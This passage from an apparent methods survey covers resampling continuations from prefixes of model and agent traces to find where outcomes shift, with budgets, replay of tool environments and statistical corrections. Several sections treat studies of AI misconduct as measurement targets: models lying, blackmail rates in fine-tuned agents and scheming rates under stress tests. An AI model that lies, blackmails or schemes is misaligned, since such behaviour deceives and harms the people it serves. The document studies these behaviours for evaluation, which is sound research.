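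Many outcomes look certain while they can still change. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that took 45 steps to fix a bug. It made its only change to the source code at step 23, and the change was correct. An observer who knew the solution could have stopped the run there and recorded a success. This would have been a prediction, though a very good one, because the agent could still have undone its fix in the remaining 22 steps.

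A token limit stops continuations whether or not their outcome is known, so p(k) becomes the probability of reaching the outcome within the limit. This caused Bulut's false breakthroughs, and the control that exposed them is simple enough to use in any study.

### Comparing a prefix with a fresh start

Suppose a prefix has 896 tokens and each continuation may add 1,024 tokens of reasoning. A solution can then have up to 1,920 tokens, so for a fair comparison, fresh attempts from the prompt should also be allowed 1,920 tokens. The prefix's *advantage* is the difference between the success rates of the continuations and the fresh attempts.

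Bulut cut each trace at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and drew four continuations from each, or eight in many of the unclear cases. For comparison, he sampled four fresh starts at each of four token limits, from 1,024 to 8,192, and interpolated between them. The fresh starts add at most about 61,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. He counted a problem as solved if at least three quarters of the attempts succeeded, and a prefix as valuable in itself if its advantage was at least 0.5 and a fresh start with 4,096 tokens did not solve the problem. The table groups the 178 problem-model pairs by result.

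| Result | Ministral-3 3B | Gemma-4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved from a prefix of at most 16 tokens | 17 | 26 |
| Solved by a fresh start with 4,096 tokens | 33 | 4 |
| Prefix valuable in itself | 0 | 1 |
| Solved only from the last cut | 8 | 0 |
| Solved partway through, without a clear advantage | 2 | 3 |
| Not reliably solved from any cut | 29 | 55 |

The only exception was the 896-token prefix, which had an advantage of 0.75. Bulut fixed the rules after studying some of the problems, and the 98 pairs he added afterwards contained no other exceptions.

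That result is easy to overinterpret because 0.5 is a large margin to require. With four attempts on each side, the difference has a standard error of up to 0.35, and Bulut regularly found advantages below 0.5. He looked closely at 13 Ministral traces in which lasting success appeared only at the last cut. Nine of them allowed an exact comparison, and continuing beat restarting in all nine, by a median of 0.31. However, a large enough fresh start solved 11 of the 13 problems. The earlier reasoning helped, mostly by saving tokens that a fresh start would have had to generate again.

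Restarts also show whether failures are due to the token limit. Among the later problems that weren't solved at once, the share that Ministral solved from scratch rose from 0% with 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192, while Gemma's share stayed between 10% and 12%. A higher limit would greatly change Ministral's curves but leave most of Gemma's as they are.

The two models were small and compressed, and they worked on mathematics problems of medium difficulty, with one base trace per problem and model. Larger models might well build up reasoning that a restart can't easily replace. In an agent's trace, the prefix may also contain file changes or information from tools that would have to be reproduced after a restart.

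Bulut's data also bear on how much early stopping can save. He took 148 cases in which one, two or three of the first four attempts had succeeded, and ran four more attempts on each. Of the eight attempts, two or fewer succeeded in 55 cases, six or more in 38, and three to five in the other 55, which is more than a third. The exact share means little, because a state with a true success rate of 0.25 falls in that middle range 32% of the time. But 58% of the cases again had one to three successes in their second four attempts, which would happen only 19% of the time at a true rate of 0.05. Many of these states were therefore undecided, and a sequential test can't settle such states with few attempts.

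### Predicting how a continuation will end

A more ambitious way to save tokens is to train a program to predict the outcome of an unfinished run and stop the run once confidence in the prediction is high. Shi and colleagues trained two classifiers on more than 21,000 finished runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the classifiers stopped about 35% of runs by agents that were not in the training data. Their predictions were right 95% of the time. Stopping these runs early saved 26% of all steps and changed each agent's measured success rate by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

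*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) compares an unfinished run with a few finished runs of the same task. A resampling study would have plenty of finished runs from the same prefix or its neighbours. On a set of customer-service tasks, the strict setting stopped 45% of runs and saved 20% of steps, and its predictions were right 84% of the time. A looser setting roughly doubled the saving, but accuracy fell to 74%. On medical diagnosis, the predictions were close to chance.

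Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, ran eight copies of an agent on each household task in a simulated environment and stopped all eight at step 10 if they had taken nearly the same actions. In a test on 100 groups, this rule stopped 21, of which 17 would have ended with eight identical outcomes. Seven of those 17 would have been all successes and ten all failures, so agreement does not show whether the runs will succeed. A researcher using this rule for resampling would have to let at least one of the eight finish. Counting stopped runs as failures would be a serious mistake, since most successes in this environment came between steps 15 and 25.

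All such predictions can bias p̂(k). In the customer-service test, 45% of runs stopped early and 16% of those predictions were wrong, so about 7% of all outcomes had the wrong label. If all the errors went the same way, the estimate would be off by about 0.07. Like a judge's mistakes, errors that cancel out over the hundreds of tasks in a benchmark may not cancel at a single prefix. If a predictor has learned that talk of costs tends to precede a lie, the sentence about the 40-euro refund in the parcel example could raise the predicted outcome of every later continuation and create a false jump.

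### Correcting the predictions

To correct the predictor's error, researchers can let some continuations finish, chosen at random before anyone sees the predictions. Suppose the software stops 100 continuations from a prefix and predicts 46 lies. Another 20 run to the end. The software predicted 8 lies among these, but there were 11, so its estimated lie rate was too low by 3/20, or 0.15. The corrected rate is 0.46 + 0.15 = 0.61.

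*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives valid confidence intervals for estimates of this kind even when the predictions are poor, but the intervals can then be wider than those from the finished runs alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the predictions less weight when they are less accurate. Simulation studies have long used the same idea under the name *control variates*. According to *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025), predictions that take almost no resources to produce reduce the number of resource-intensive observations needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between prediction and outcome.

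In resampling, predictions use tokens because the model has to write the text they are based on. In the example, the 20 finished runs alone would give a standard error of 0.11, and the corrected estimate has one of about 0.09, a small gain for 100 partial continuations. In general, predictions save tokens only if ρ² is larger than the fraction of the continuation that the predictor reads. When both outcomes are equally likely, a predictor that is right 90% of the time has a ρ² of 0.64. With the best mix of partial and full continuations, it saves 32% of the tokens if it reads the first tenth of the text, 20% if it reads the first fifth, and 2% if it reads half.

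A predictor that stops only the runs it predicts with high confidence needs a slightly different correction. The researcher lets a random share of those runs finish anyway and scales up the errors found among them. If one run in four finishes, each error counts four times. This scaling adds a lot of noise. With the accuracy and savings that Shi and colleagues report on SWE-bench Verified, and p near 0.5, the best choice is to let 46% of the runs finish, and the saving at equal precision drops from 26% to about 7%. With the figures that Gill and colleagues report for customer service, no share gives any saving. They did let four of every 16 runs finish in one version of their method, but they used the results to train an agent, which tolerates more noise than measuring a jump.

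Such a correction can help even less when combined with a confidence sequence. Li and colleagues used control variates to remove much of the luck from poker results, which reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. With an approximate confidence sequence, the uncorrected results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as the corrected ones to reach the target precision. With an exact sequence, they needed only 1.37 times as many, because the exact version has to allow for the largest possible payoff. Counting an error four times also widens the range of possible values.

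Current predictors therefore seem to offer little for a study of individual jumps. They are more useful for a first look at many traces, where moderate bias matters less and the researcher will resample the interesting prefixes in full.

### Giving up on a trace

Researchers can save the most by not analysing a trace at all. To screen a trace quickly, they can draw a few runs from its prompt and drop the trace if all the runs end the same way. Gill and colleagues drew ten runs per task and discarded every task in which all ten succeeded or all ten failed.

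Such a screen also discards some tasks that are open but lopsided, because a task with a 10% success rate fails ten times in a row 35% of the time. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) notes that a few runs per task therefore tend to understate how many tasks are open.

This rule would be the wrong one for a study of rare misconduct, because if ten runs from the prompt are all honest but the base trace ends in a lie, the trace contains the large rise that the researcher wants to find. It would be better to drop traces that end the same way as the runs from the prompt. If all ten runs contain a lie, p(0) is at least 0.74 with 95% confidence, so the net rise in a deceptive trace is at most 0.26. The trace could still contain a fall and a recovery, but large ones are uncommon. With p(0) = 0.9, the limit on squared jumps allows deceptive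 traces at most 1.1 jumps of 0.3 on average. A few continuations from the middle of the trace would detect a long dip.

Flat estimates at the first few cuts are not a reason to stop sampling a trace either. Suppose a trace ends in a lie, and the estimated probability of a lie is about 0.2 at the start and after one, two and three quarters of the text. Unless those estimates are badly off, nearly the whole rise of 0.8 lies in the last quarter. With evenly spaced cuts, sampling that quarter also takes only a sixteenth of the tokens generated in a full sweep.

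Lee, Qi and colleagues give up on a question after only weak evidence that no answer dominates, because the leading answer in such cases is usually wrong. This rule makes sense when the goal is to get an answer, but in a resampling study it would abandon many of the most informative prefixes, because an even split between outcomes often occurs in the stretch before a decision.

Stopping early makes more sense when the remaining samples are unlikely to settle the question. Medical researchers call a check for this a *futility analysis*. Suppose a researcher plans to compare two neighbouring prefixes with 44 continuations each, enough to detect a jump of 0.3 with 80% power. After 22 from each, the researcher stops if the later prefix has no more lies than the earlier one. If there is no real jump, the comparison stops early about half the time, which saves a quarter of the samples on average.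 If there is a real jump of 0.3, it stops early only about 2% of the time, and most of those comparisons would have missed the jump anyway, so the power falls by less than one percentage point.

This check needs no stricter significance level, because stopping without a finding can't create a false positive. But the researcher must keep to it, because abandoning prefixes that look flat and drawing extra continuations from those that look promising would bring back the errors of repeated testing.

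Dropping traces also changes which traces the results describe. If a researcher analyses only traces whose start was open, the share with a large jump will probably be higher than among all traces. Researchers could show how much difference the selection makes by reporting how many traces each rule removed and fully analysing a small random sample of those removed.

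## Long agent traces with tools

A model that reasons about a maths problem can continue from any prefix, because it needs only the text. An agent also changes the computer it works on. Suppose a coding agent corrects a file at step 12, and a researcher wants continuations from step 20. If the researcher gives the agent the transcript of the first 20 steps with an untouched copy of the code, the files will lack the correction recorded in the transcript. The next test will fail for a reason the transcript doesn't explain, and the estimate of p(k) will describe a situation that never occurred in the base trace.

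A continuation has to start from the same files, running programs and outside services as well as the same text. Tools also add waiting time to every step. Most agents have a step limit, so a continuation from late in the trace has fewer steps left than one from the beginning.

### Replaying the commands

The simplest way to rebuild an earlier state is to start from a clean copy of the environment and run the recorded commands again. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *MiRL*, did this to train an agent that works in a command shell. They wanted training runs to begin just before the agent's typical mistakes, so they re-ran the commands of 640 prefixes, each in a fresh container (an isolated set of files and programs). They kept only the 219 prefixes (34%) in which every command printed exactly what it had the first time. Many commands print something different each time because their output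 depends on the clock, randomness or the network.

Shen and colleagues replayed complete runs of a coding agent, and 70 of 94 (74%) passed. A complete run has more chances for a mismatch than a prefix does, so the higher rate probably comes from a more tolerant comparison, though the tasks differed too. The researchers wrote 26 rules to hide harmless differences such as timestamps and temporary file names. They also accepted outputs with the same lines in a different order, or merely the same characters. Their counts suggest that only 28 runs (30%) would have passed without this last kind of tolerance, which is close to the rate in *MiRL*.

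Tolerant matching can miss real differences, such as the one between "12 failed" and "21 failed", which contain the same characters. Shen and colleagues reduced this risk by also comparing return codes and the set of changed files after each step. Among failed replays, the median first mismatch came at step 17, so a study of early prefixes would lose fewer traces.

Discarding traces that don't replay can bias a study, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. In the coding study, replay worked for 90% of the runs that hit the step limit but only 60% of the longer runs that ended with a submitted solution. The researchers substituted other runs from the same group for those that didn't replay, which limits the effect on the mix of runs but can't restore the kinds of work that involve unpredictable output.

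### Saving snapshots

Without snapshots of the saved state, each continuation must first repeat every step before its cut, which roughly doubles the number of commands in a study with evenly spaced cuts. Shen and colleagues replayed each run once and saved the container at regular points, making 1,036 snapshots in total. To start from a step between snapshots, they loaded the nearest earlier one and replayed the few commands leading up to that step.

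Tian and colleagues decided not to save a snapshot at every step because snapshots take up storage. An ordinary container snapshot saves files but not the memory of running programs. That is enough if each command finishes before the next begins. But if the agent started a database server at step 10, the server won't be running after a snapshot from step 20 is restored.

Loading a snapshot takes time too, and each continuation needs its own copy because the continuation will change the files. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, measured this time while training a coding agent. Their method returns to as many as four decisions in each run, has the agent take a different action at each one, and compares the outcome with the original. For a batch of 64 runs, saving and restoring states took 36.2 seconds, while generating the alternative continuations took 28.1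 seconds.

These costs can decide whether the method is worthwhile. With equal hardware time, the agent trained this way solved 36.2% of test tasks, against 33.4% after ordinary training. When Li and colleagues doubled the cost of saving, restoring and replaying, the first figure fell to 34.8%, and at four times the cost it was 33.2%, so the advantage had gone. (They ran this comparison only once per setting.)

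### Outside services and tool failures

A container snapshot doesn't include the websites and package servers that an agent uses. Li and colleagues replaced these with simulations. They froze a copy of the package index, and for the few tasks whose tests contact a website, they recorded each request and its reply, then played the replies back during training.

A recorded reply is useful only if the agent sends the same request again. Li and colleagues exclude a task when a request has no match. In a resampling study, applying this rule to continuations would leave mainly those that resemble the base trace, because the ones that depart furthest from it are the most likely to contain new requests. A language model could generate the missing replies, but p(k) would then be the outcome probability in a simulated environment. Shen and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their agent no network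 access.

Tests can give different results on the same code even without outside services. Li and colleagues ran the known correct solution to each task three times and discarded 6.8% of tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another because the results varied. This check is much easier to pass than a replay because it covers only the final tests of one solution, not everything an agent might do on the way.

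Tools can also fail. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on infrastructure for training agents, describes a system that discards runs spoiled by failed requests or inconsistent tool replies and starts new ones from the same state. Discarding runs removes noise if the tool caused the problem, but it introduces bias if the agent did. Shen and colleagues dropped and replaced 178 continuations after their software had killed a runaway process. Most came from one task where the natural wrong solution is an endless loop. Those continuations were failures, so replacing them can only raise the estimated success rate.

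Generated token counts also leave out the time spent waiting for tools to run. *Let It Flow* cites earlier work in which interaction with the environment took more than 15% of total training time. If a study runs 15,000 continuations of 40 steps and each command takes five seconds, the commands alone take about 830 hours. The GPU can work on other continuations while a command runs, so the researcher mainly needs enough containers to run many commands at once.

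### A search through 47 failed runs

Shen and colleagues have done the most detailed resampling study of long agent runs so far. They ran Qwen3.6-27B on 150 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with eight attempts per task and up to 100 steps per attempt. The agent succeeded in 68% of the attempts. The researchers then took 47 failed runs from tasks that the agent solved in only some of its attempts, and estimated how the probability of success fell along each run.

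Their search has five stages. It uses the widely spaced starting points described earlier, which they call anchors.

| Stage | What happens | Continuations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 8 continuations from every anchor | 111 |
| Bisection | 8 at each midpoint, in up to three intervals with a drop of at least 0.25 | 35 |
| Confirmation | Both sides of the largest drop raised to 32 | 72 |
| Point of no return | Up to 24 at prefixes from which nothing has succeeded | 58 |
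| Label tests | At least 16 on each side of steps that language models named as the mistake | 55 |

The total was 15,576 continuations, or 331 per run. The agent's average attempt had 61 steps, so a full sweep with 32 continuations per step would take 1,952, about six times as many. The 47 failed runs were longer, averaging 78 steps, so sweeping all of them would have taken roughly 117,500 continuations, 7.5 times the actual number. Even with 32 continuations per step, a drop would have to be about 0.5 for the sweep to have an 80% chance of detecting it after a correction for 61 boundaries.

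In one run, the agent was fixing a spacing fault in the plotting library Matplotlib. Nine of the 32 continuations sampled after step 5 succeeded. At step 6 the agent decided the fault must be in a different part of the code and searched there, and none of the 32 continuations sampled after that step succeeded. The search command itself was harmless, but the agent's decision had changed the direction of the work.

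Three of the four language models that judged this transcript placed the first mistake at step 17, where the agent stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth chose step 49. Across all 47 runs, the four judges named 95 distinct steps that the researchers could test directly, and the estimated success rate did not fall at 67% of them. With 16 continuations from each side of a step, the estimate would not fall 57% of the time if the true success rate stayed at 0.5, and almost always if it stayed near zero. The steps the judges chose were therefore little more likely to show a drop than steps that had no effect on success.

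*Let It Flow* describes a search in the opposite direction, through successful runs. The program restarts the agent just before the last action, then moves the restart point back one action at a time. If the success rate falls clearly when the restart point moves back past an action, the agent can't yet reliably produce that action. This order begins with the shortest samples, but if the decisive action is early, the program has to test everything after it first. In the study of failed runs, the largest drop came 28% of the way through in the median case. Working back to that point would cover 72% of the steps and generate about 52% of the text of a full sweep. *Let It Flow* settled on restarting from several places at once, which it found more efficient overall.

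### How often the search follows noise

The screening stage is the weakest part of Shen and colleagues' design. With eight continuations from each of two anchors and a true probability of 0.5 at both, the difference has a standard error of 0.25, which is also the threshold for a closer look. A drop that large occurs by chance in 23% of intervals. If the true probability stays at 0.5 over five consecutive intervals, at least one will show such a drop 81% of the time.

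Real drops can also go undetected. If the success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 between two anchors, the estimates differ by at least 0.25 only 70% of the time. Bisection then samples eight more continuations at each midpoint, and for a drop of this size, each halving picks the wrong half 20–25% of the time.

Confirming a drop with 32 continuations per side helps, but the standard error of the difference is still about 0.12. The 32 also include the eight that made the drop look large, so about a quarter of the initial exaggeration remains. In the published results, the confirmed drop shrank so much in 34 of the 47 runs that a different drop, not fully confirmed, became the largest. The search could have kept confirming whichever drop was largest until the largest was one it had already confirmed.

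Shen and colleagues tested how reproducible the screening was by repeating it at 30 anchors. The two estimates agreed exactly at 21 anchors, including 15 where no continuation succeeded either time. At the 15 anchors where at least one continuation succeeded, only six pairs of estimates agreed.

Their main test was a *bootstrap*, a simulation that draws new outcomes from the estimated curves and runs the search on them. Because the simulated curves are known, the search result can be compared with their actual largest drop. Leaving out confirmation cut the search from 276 continuations to 147, but it lowered the share of exact results from the 28% mentioned earlier to 16%. The search without confirmation reported a drop in 82% of simulations instead of 64%, so many of the drops it reported were presumably noise.

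The search performed much better on artificial curves with one large drop. When the drop was at least 0.4, it landed within one step of the right place 94% of the time. Real runs rarely had drops that large. Calculated from the published figures for each run, the median largest drop was between 0.17 and 0.18, and only 7 of the 47 runs had a drop of at least 0.3. Near a probability of 0.5, confirming a drop of 0.175 takes about 130 continuations on each side of it, four times as many as the schedule allows.

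An even division of the same budget would give about four continuations per step in a 78-step run. If the success rate is 0.5 until one step takes it to zero, change-point detection would place the change directly after the last prefix with a success, which is correct about 94% of the time. So for a clean collapse, the adaptive search is not clearly more accurate, but it needs far fewer saved states. Neither design can reliably pick out one step from a series of small losses.

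Of the 47 failures, 30 counted as gradual and 17 as abrupt. The classification depends only on the largest drop's share of the loss, however small the loss was. Four of the abrupt failures started with an estimated success rate of 0.12 or less, so their largest drops were no more than about 0.06. The bootstrap found the exact step only 39% of the time for abrupt failures and 22% for gradual ones.

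Finding the region where the agent lost its chance of success is easier than finding the exact step. In the bootstrap, the curve within ten steps of the reported step contained an average of 44% of the largest drop with the full schedule and 30% without confirmation. Shen and colleagues argue that researchers should score methods for locating failures by how much of the loss they capture rather than by whether they name an exact step.

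### Certifying the point of no return

Shen and colleagues consider the point of no return more robust than the largest drop, because the search certifies it with a stated error rate. They require the upper end of a one-sided 95% Wilson interval to be below 0.15. With 24 continuations, all 24 must fail, which gives an upper limit of 0.10. A single success would raise the limit to about 0.17. If the true success rate were 0.15, 24 failures in a row would occur only 2% of the time.

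The search certified a point in all 47 runs, a median of six steps after the largest drop. In the artificial data, it certified a point on every curve that reached zero and on none of the flat ones. The published bootstrap results don't include the point of no return, so they don't show how much its position would vary between repetitions, which could be a lot on a gradual curve. A prefix with a true success rate of 0.05 is well below the margin, but all 24 continuations from it will fail only 29% of the time, so the certified point will often come too late.

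The certificate also doesn't establish that the probability of success stays low at every later prefix, as the definition of a point of no return requires. Many later anchors have only eight continuations, and eight failures are compatible with a success rate of 0.25. In one run on the documentation tool Sphinx, the search certified step 76, but the fitted curve drops most, by about 0.2, at step 98. Either the agent's chances recovered in between or one of the estimates is wrong. A few more continuations from two or three later prefixes would make such cases less likely.

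### When the agent runs out of steps

A continuation from step 70 of a run with a 100-step limit has 30 steps left. If the agent typically needs 50 more steps to finish, it will usually fail, whatever it has done so far. The outcome curve then falls because the agent is running out of steps. Bulut's token limit caused the opposite error, where curves rose because the remaining work had become short enough to fit within the limit.

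In the study by Shen and colleagues, 31% of continuations used up their remaining steps, and these all counted as failures. The share was 6% among continuations of base traces that had ended with a submitted solution, and 62% among continuations of the 18 base traces that had hit the step limit.

To measure the effect, the researchers rescreened ten runs and gave every continuation a full 100 steps. The largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six runs and moved later in four, including two where it moved to the last step. In those two runs, the agent could still have solved the task from almost any point with more steps, so the drops in the original curves reflected a shortage of steps rather than a fatal mistake.

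The researchers repeated the whole study with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which solved only 34% of its attempts and hit the step limit in 48%. They analysed 60 failed runs with 20,720 continuations and again found more gradual failures (40) than abrupt ones (20). But 58% of these continuations ran out of steps, and with a full step allowance the largest drop moved later in all ten runs they checked. The curves for this agent therefore mainly show when it had too few steps left, and are weak evidence about where it went wrong.

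The right version of the limit depends on the purpose. Deciding whether to stop a running agent requires the probability of success within the remaining steps, while looking for the mistake requires a fixed allowance at every prefix. Running a few prefixes both ways shows whether the difference matters.

A third comparison is with a fresh start. Shen and colleagues looked for the earliest step at which starting over, with only the remaining steps available, appeared to beat continuing by at least 0.10. They found such a step in 30 of the 47 runs and tested each one with eight new attempts. The new attempts succeeded 39% of the time, against an estimated 26% for continuing.

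The average combines two different groups of runs. In 13 of the 30 runs, the chosen step was step 0, before the agent had done anything. Starting over is the same as continuing at that point, so any apparent advantage can only have been noise. The new attempts in these runs succeeded 26% of the time, almost the same as the 27% estimated for continuing. In the other 17 runs, they succeeded 49% of the time, against an estimated 25% for continuing. The benefit of starting over in these 17 runs was thus about twice the average, although the 25% may be a little low because the researchers chose these steps partly for their low estimates.

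### Sharing random numbers between prefixes

People who simulate factories or networks often compare two options under the same random events, a technique known as *common random numbers*. It works because the variance of a difference between two results X and Y is

Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2·Cov(X, Y).

If the same events tend to help or hurt both options, the covariance is positive and the difference between them is less noisy. With independent runs, the covariance is zero.

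Mohammadi Ruzbahani (2026), in *Gather or Act?*, used this method in a simulated chemical plant where an operator has to respond to faults. At each decision, the program saves the state of the simulation, including its random number generators. It then tries every available action four times, using the same four sets of random events for each action, while fixed rules choose all later actions. The variance of the differences between actions was 14.0% of what independent runs would give in one set of incidents and 22.1% in another, so each run added as much precision as about seven independent runs in the first set and four and a half in the second. The method is guaranteed to reduce variance only under certain conditions, for example if each random input pushes both results in the same direction, so Mohammadi Ruzbahani measured the gain.

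A random event in the plant, such as a disturbance in the second hour, is the same whichever action the operator takes. When a model generates text, the token that a random number selects depends on the preceding text. Suppose the next word is "courier" with probability 0.6 and "warehouse" with probability 0.4 after one prefix, while both have probability 0.5 after another. If the software assigns the lower part of the range to "courier", a random number of 0.55 selects "courier" after the first prefix and "warehouse" after the second. From then on the texts differ, and the same random numbers select unrelated words.

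If only 1% of tokens cause such a split, 37% of pairs still match after 100 tokens and fewer than one in 20,000 after 1,000. Two successive prefixes of an agent trace differ by a whole step, so their continuations will usually diverge immediately. After that the outcomes are nearly independent, so using the same seeds does no harm but saves almost nothing.

Even a perfect match would help less than in the chemical plant, because the outcome is only yes or no. If the success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the variance of the difference is 0.41/m with independent continuations. It drops to 0.21/m with the best possible pairing, in which every continuation that succeeds from the later prefix has a partner that succeeds from the earlier one. The same precision would then take about half as many samples.

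Shared random numbers can still be useful for the agent's environment. If a simulated customer's requests vary from run to run, giving both sets of continuations the same customers removes part of the noise. The benefit depends on how much of the variation comes from the customers. A coding environment that always responds the same way has no randomness to share, and Li and colleagues point out that all the randomness of the model's own choices remains.

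They found a positive covariance between original runs and their alternatives, which rose from 0.044 to 0.128 during training. This came from grouping runs by task and by similar openings, since two runs on an easy task tend to succeed together, and not from shared random numbers. Comparing two fixed prefixes of one trace already removes such differences between tasks, but the continuations are still random. With one continuation on each side, as in their main experiments, the difference has a standard error of up to 0.71. Training can average this error over as many as 96,000 comparisons, whereas a researcher studying one decision in one trace has to reduce it by drawing more continuations for that decision.

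## Deciding which traces to analyse and how to split the budget

A trace can show a change only if its outcome was still undecided when the model began to write. Running the model a few times from the prompt shows whether it was, and takes very little compute compared with a full analysis.

Shen and colleagues screened their coding tasks this way. Their main agent attempted each of 150 tasks eight times, with these results.

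| Successes in 8 runs | Tasks | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 224 |
| 1 | 8 | 56 |
| 2 to 6 | 21 | 84 |
| 7 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 77 | 0 |

They took failed runs only from the 21 tasks in the middle row. About three quarters of all failures came from tasks that the agent solved at most once, where the chance of success was so low from the start that it could hardly fall further.

Their reason for leaving out the 16 failures in the fourth row is less convincing. They argue that such a failure is a rare draw whose curve stays near 1 until late. But these curves fall from near 0.9 to 0, the largest net fall in the pool, so a study of surprising failures should start with these 16.

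Eight runs give only a rough screen. A task with a true success rate of 0.5 lands in the middle row 93% of the time, but so does a task with a rate of 0.2 about half the time and one with a rate of 0.1 19% of the time. When Shen and colleagues estimated the success rate at the start of each selected run, the estimates ranged from 0.05 to 1.00. Three runs of one Django task started below 0.08, so analysing them could show almost nothing. Another 20 or 30 runs from the prompt of each selected trace would identify such cases, and the study needs a good estimate of p(0) anyway.

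Each model needs its own screen. In the same study, 44 of the 150 tasks fell in the middle row for the smaller agent, compared with 21 for the larger one. In the résumé study, Macar and colleagues ran their model 100 times on each prompt in an existing collection and kept the eight prompts whose answers varied. On average, these prompts led to an interview 46% of the time.

### Rare outcomes

If a model lies in 1% of its runs, it takes 100 runs on average to get one deceptive trace, and 299 to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of fine-tuned agents, reports blackmail rates of 0.0% and 0.3% for two of its models and draws no conclusions from those rates. At 0.3%, it takes about 330 runs on average to get one blackmail trace.

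Once a researcher has one deceptive trace, resampling it produces more lies than starting again from the prompt. If half the continuations from a prefix contain a lie, 50 continuations will include about 25 lies. Getting 25 lies from the prompt, where about 1% of runs contain one, would take 2,500 full runs, and different text would precede each lie. Bisecting a 64-sentence trace with 50 continuations at each of six cuts generates about as much text as 150 full runs, which is only somewhat more than the 100 or so needed to find a second deceptive trace.

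The early part of such a trace is hard to study, though. If the probability of the lie rises from 0.01 to 0.04 between two prefixes, the lie becomes four times as likely, but detecting the rise takes about 420 continuations from each prefix. With 50 from each, the earlier prefix produces 0.5 lies on average and the later one 2, far too few to tell the two prefixes apart.

A researcher can also move to a setting where the behaviour is more common. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for scheming by AI agents, reports rates of 0.0%, 2.2%, 50.0%, 56.5% and 93.1% in five setups. The setups with rates of 50.0% and 56.5% would supply many open traces. The curves would then describe how scheming arises in those setups, which may differ from how it arises where it is rare.

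### Why selected traces don't give the overall rate

Merrill and Srivastava kept one honest and one deceptive trace from each situation, so half of their corpus is deceptive by design. Neither that share nor an average of the outcome curves measures how often the models lie.

Suppose that p(0) is 0.01 and that the probability of a lie averages 0.40 halfway through the deceptive traces. Across all randomly drawn traces, the average at the halfway point is still 0.01, because of the martingale property. The deceptive traces contribute 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004 to that average, so the honest ones must average about 0.006. Averaging only the deceptive traces would overstate the rate fortyfold.

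Researchers can correct for selection by recording each trace's chance of being picked and weighting the trace by the inverse of that chance, as in the correction for runs that a predictor stopped early. If a study analyses every deceptive trace and a random 1 in 50 of the honest traces, each honest trace it analyses counts 50 times in the average. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the same principle in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* to train agents that search for evidence. They replay only some of an agent's decisions, but every eligible decision has a known chance of being replayed, and they divide each correction by that chance.

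One deceptive trace is also poor evidence of how the model usually answers that prompt. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) sampled five reasoning traces from models for each of a set of moral dilemmas. When the first answer was deceptive, the other four disagreed with it far more often than when it was honest. They take this as a sign that deceptive states are less stable inside the model. Base rates could also produce much of this pattern. If every dilemma had a 20% chance of a deceptive answer, each later answer would disagree with a deceptive first answer 80% of the time and with an honest one 20% of the time. Under either explanation, a deceptive base trace often comes from a prompt that usually leads to honest answers.

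Estimating the rate of an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about a million ordinary runs, and only around ten of those would show the event. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tried to reduce the number of runs by steering samples towards promising prefixes. Their program writes many texts in parallel and pauses at checkpoints to sort them into groups. It then gives each group about the same number of copies to continue, whatever the group's probability. If a group represents 2% of the probability and receives 100 copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.02%. At the end, the program adds up the weights of the texts that show the event, which gives an unbiased estimate however it formed the groups.

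The savings were modest. In a test where a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000, the best grouping matched the precision of ordinary sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. Grouping by how toxic the text already was did worse than ordinary sampling, because early text is rarely a good guide to how the story ends. Even with the best grouping, one estimate from 14,336 samples had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself. The average of 40 such estimates came within 5% of the reference value, but its standard error was about 25%, so the close match was partly luck.

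### More traces or more samples per trace

Many studies want an average over traces, such as the mean probability of a lie at the halfway point. Two kinds of variation limit its precision. The true value differs from trace to trace, with variance σ_b², and each continuation adds sampling noise, with variance σ_w². *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same division for benchmarks and calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance. With J traces and m continuations for each,

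variance of the average = σ_b²/J + σ_w²/(J·m).

More continuations shrink only the second term. More traces shrink both.

Suppose the probability at the halfway point averages 0.5 across traces, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then σ_b² is 0.09 and σ_w², the average of p(1−p), is 0.16. The table shows three ways to use 500 continuations.

| Traces | Continuations per trace | Standard error of the average |
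|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.135 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.046 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.022 |

Sampling 100 continuations on each of five traces gives precise estimates for those five traces but an imprecise estimate of the average over all traces. Almost all of the error in that average comes from having only five traces.

This comparison treats new traces as free. If each trace costs c_t and each continuation c_s, a budget B covers J = B/(c_t + m·c_s) traces, and the variance becomes

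(σ_b² + σ_w²/m)·(c_t + m·c_s)/B.

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on m: m·c_s·σ_b², which grows with m, and c_t·σ_w²/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

best m = √(c_t/c_s) × σ_w/σ_b.

If finding and preparing a trace takes as much compute as 20 continuations, the best m in the example is 6, though m = 10 gives a standard error only about 2% larger. In this example, 100 continuations per trace are better than 10 only if each trace takes more compute than about 560 continuations. This can happen when the outcome is rare. A continuation from the halfway point is half as long as a full run, so if an outcome occurs in fewer than about 0.36% of runs, the search for a trace alone takes more compute than 560 continuations on average.

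Measuring a jump takes more samples per trace than measuring a level, because each measurement is a difference between two noisy results. If the true jump at some kind of sentence varies between traces with a standard deviation of 0.15, and each trace again has a fixed overhead equal to 20 continuations, the best design uses about 15 continuations on each side of the sentence.

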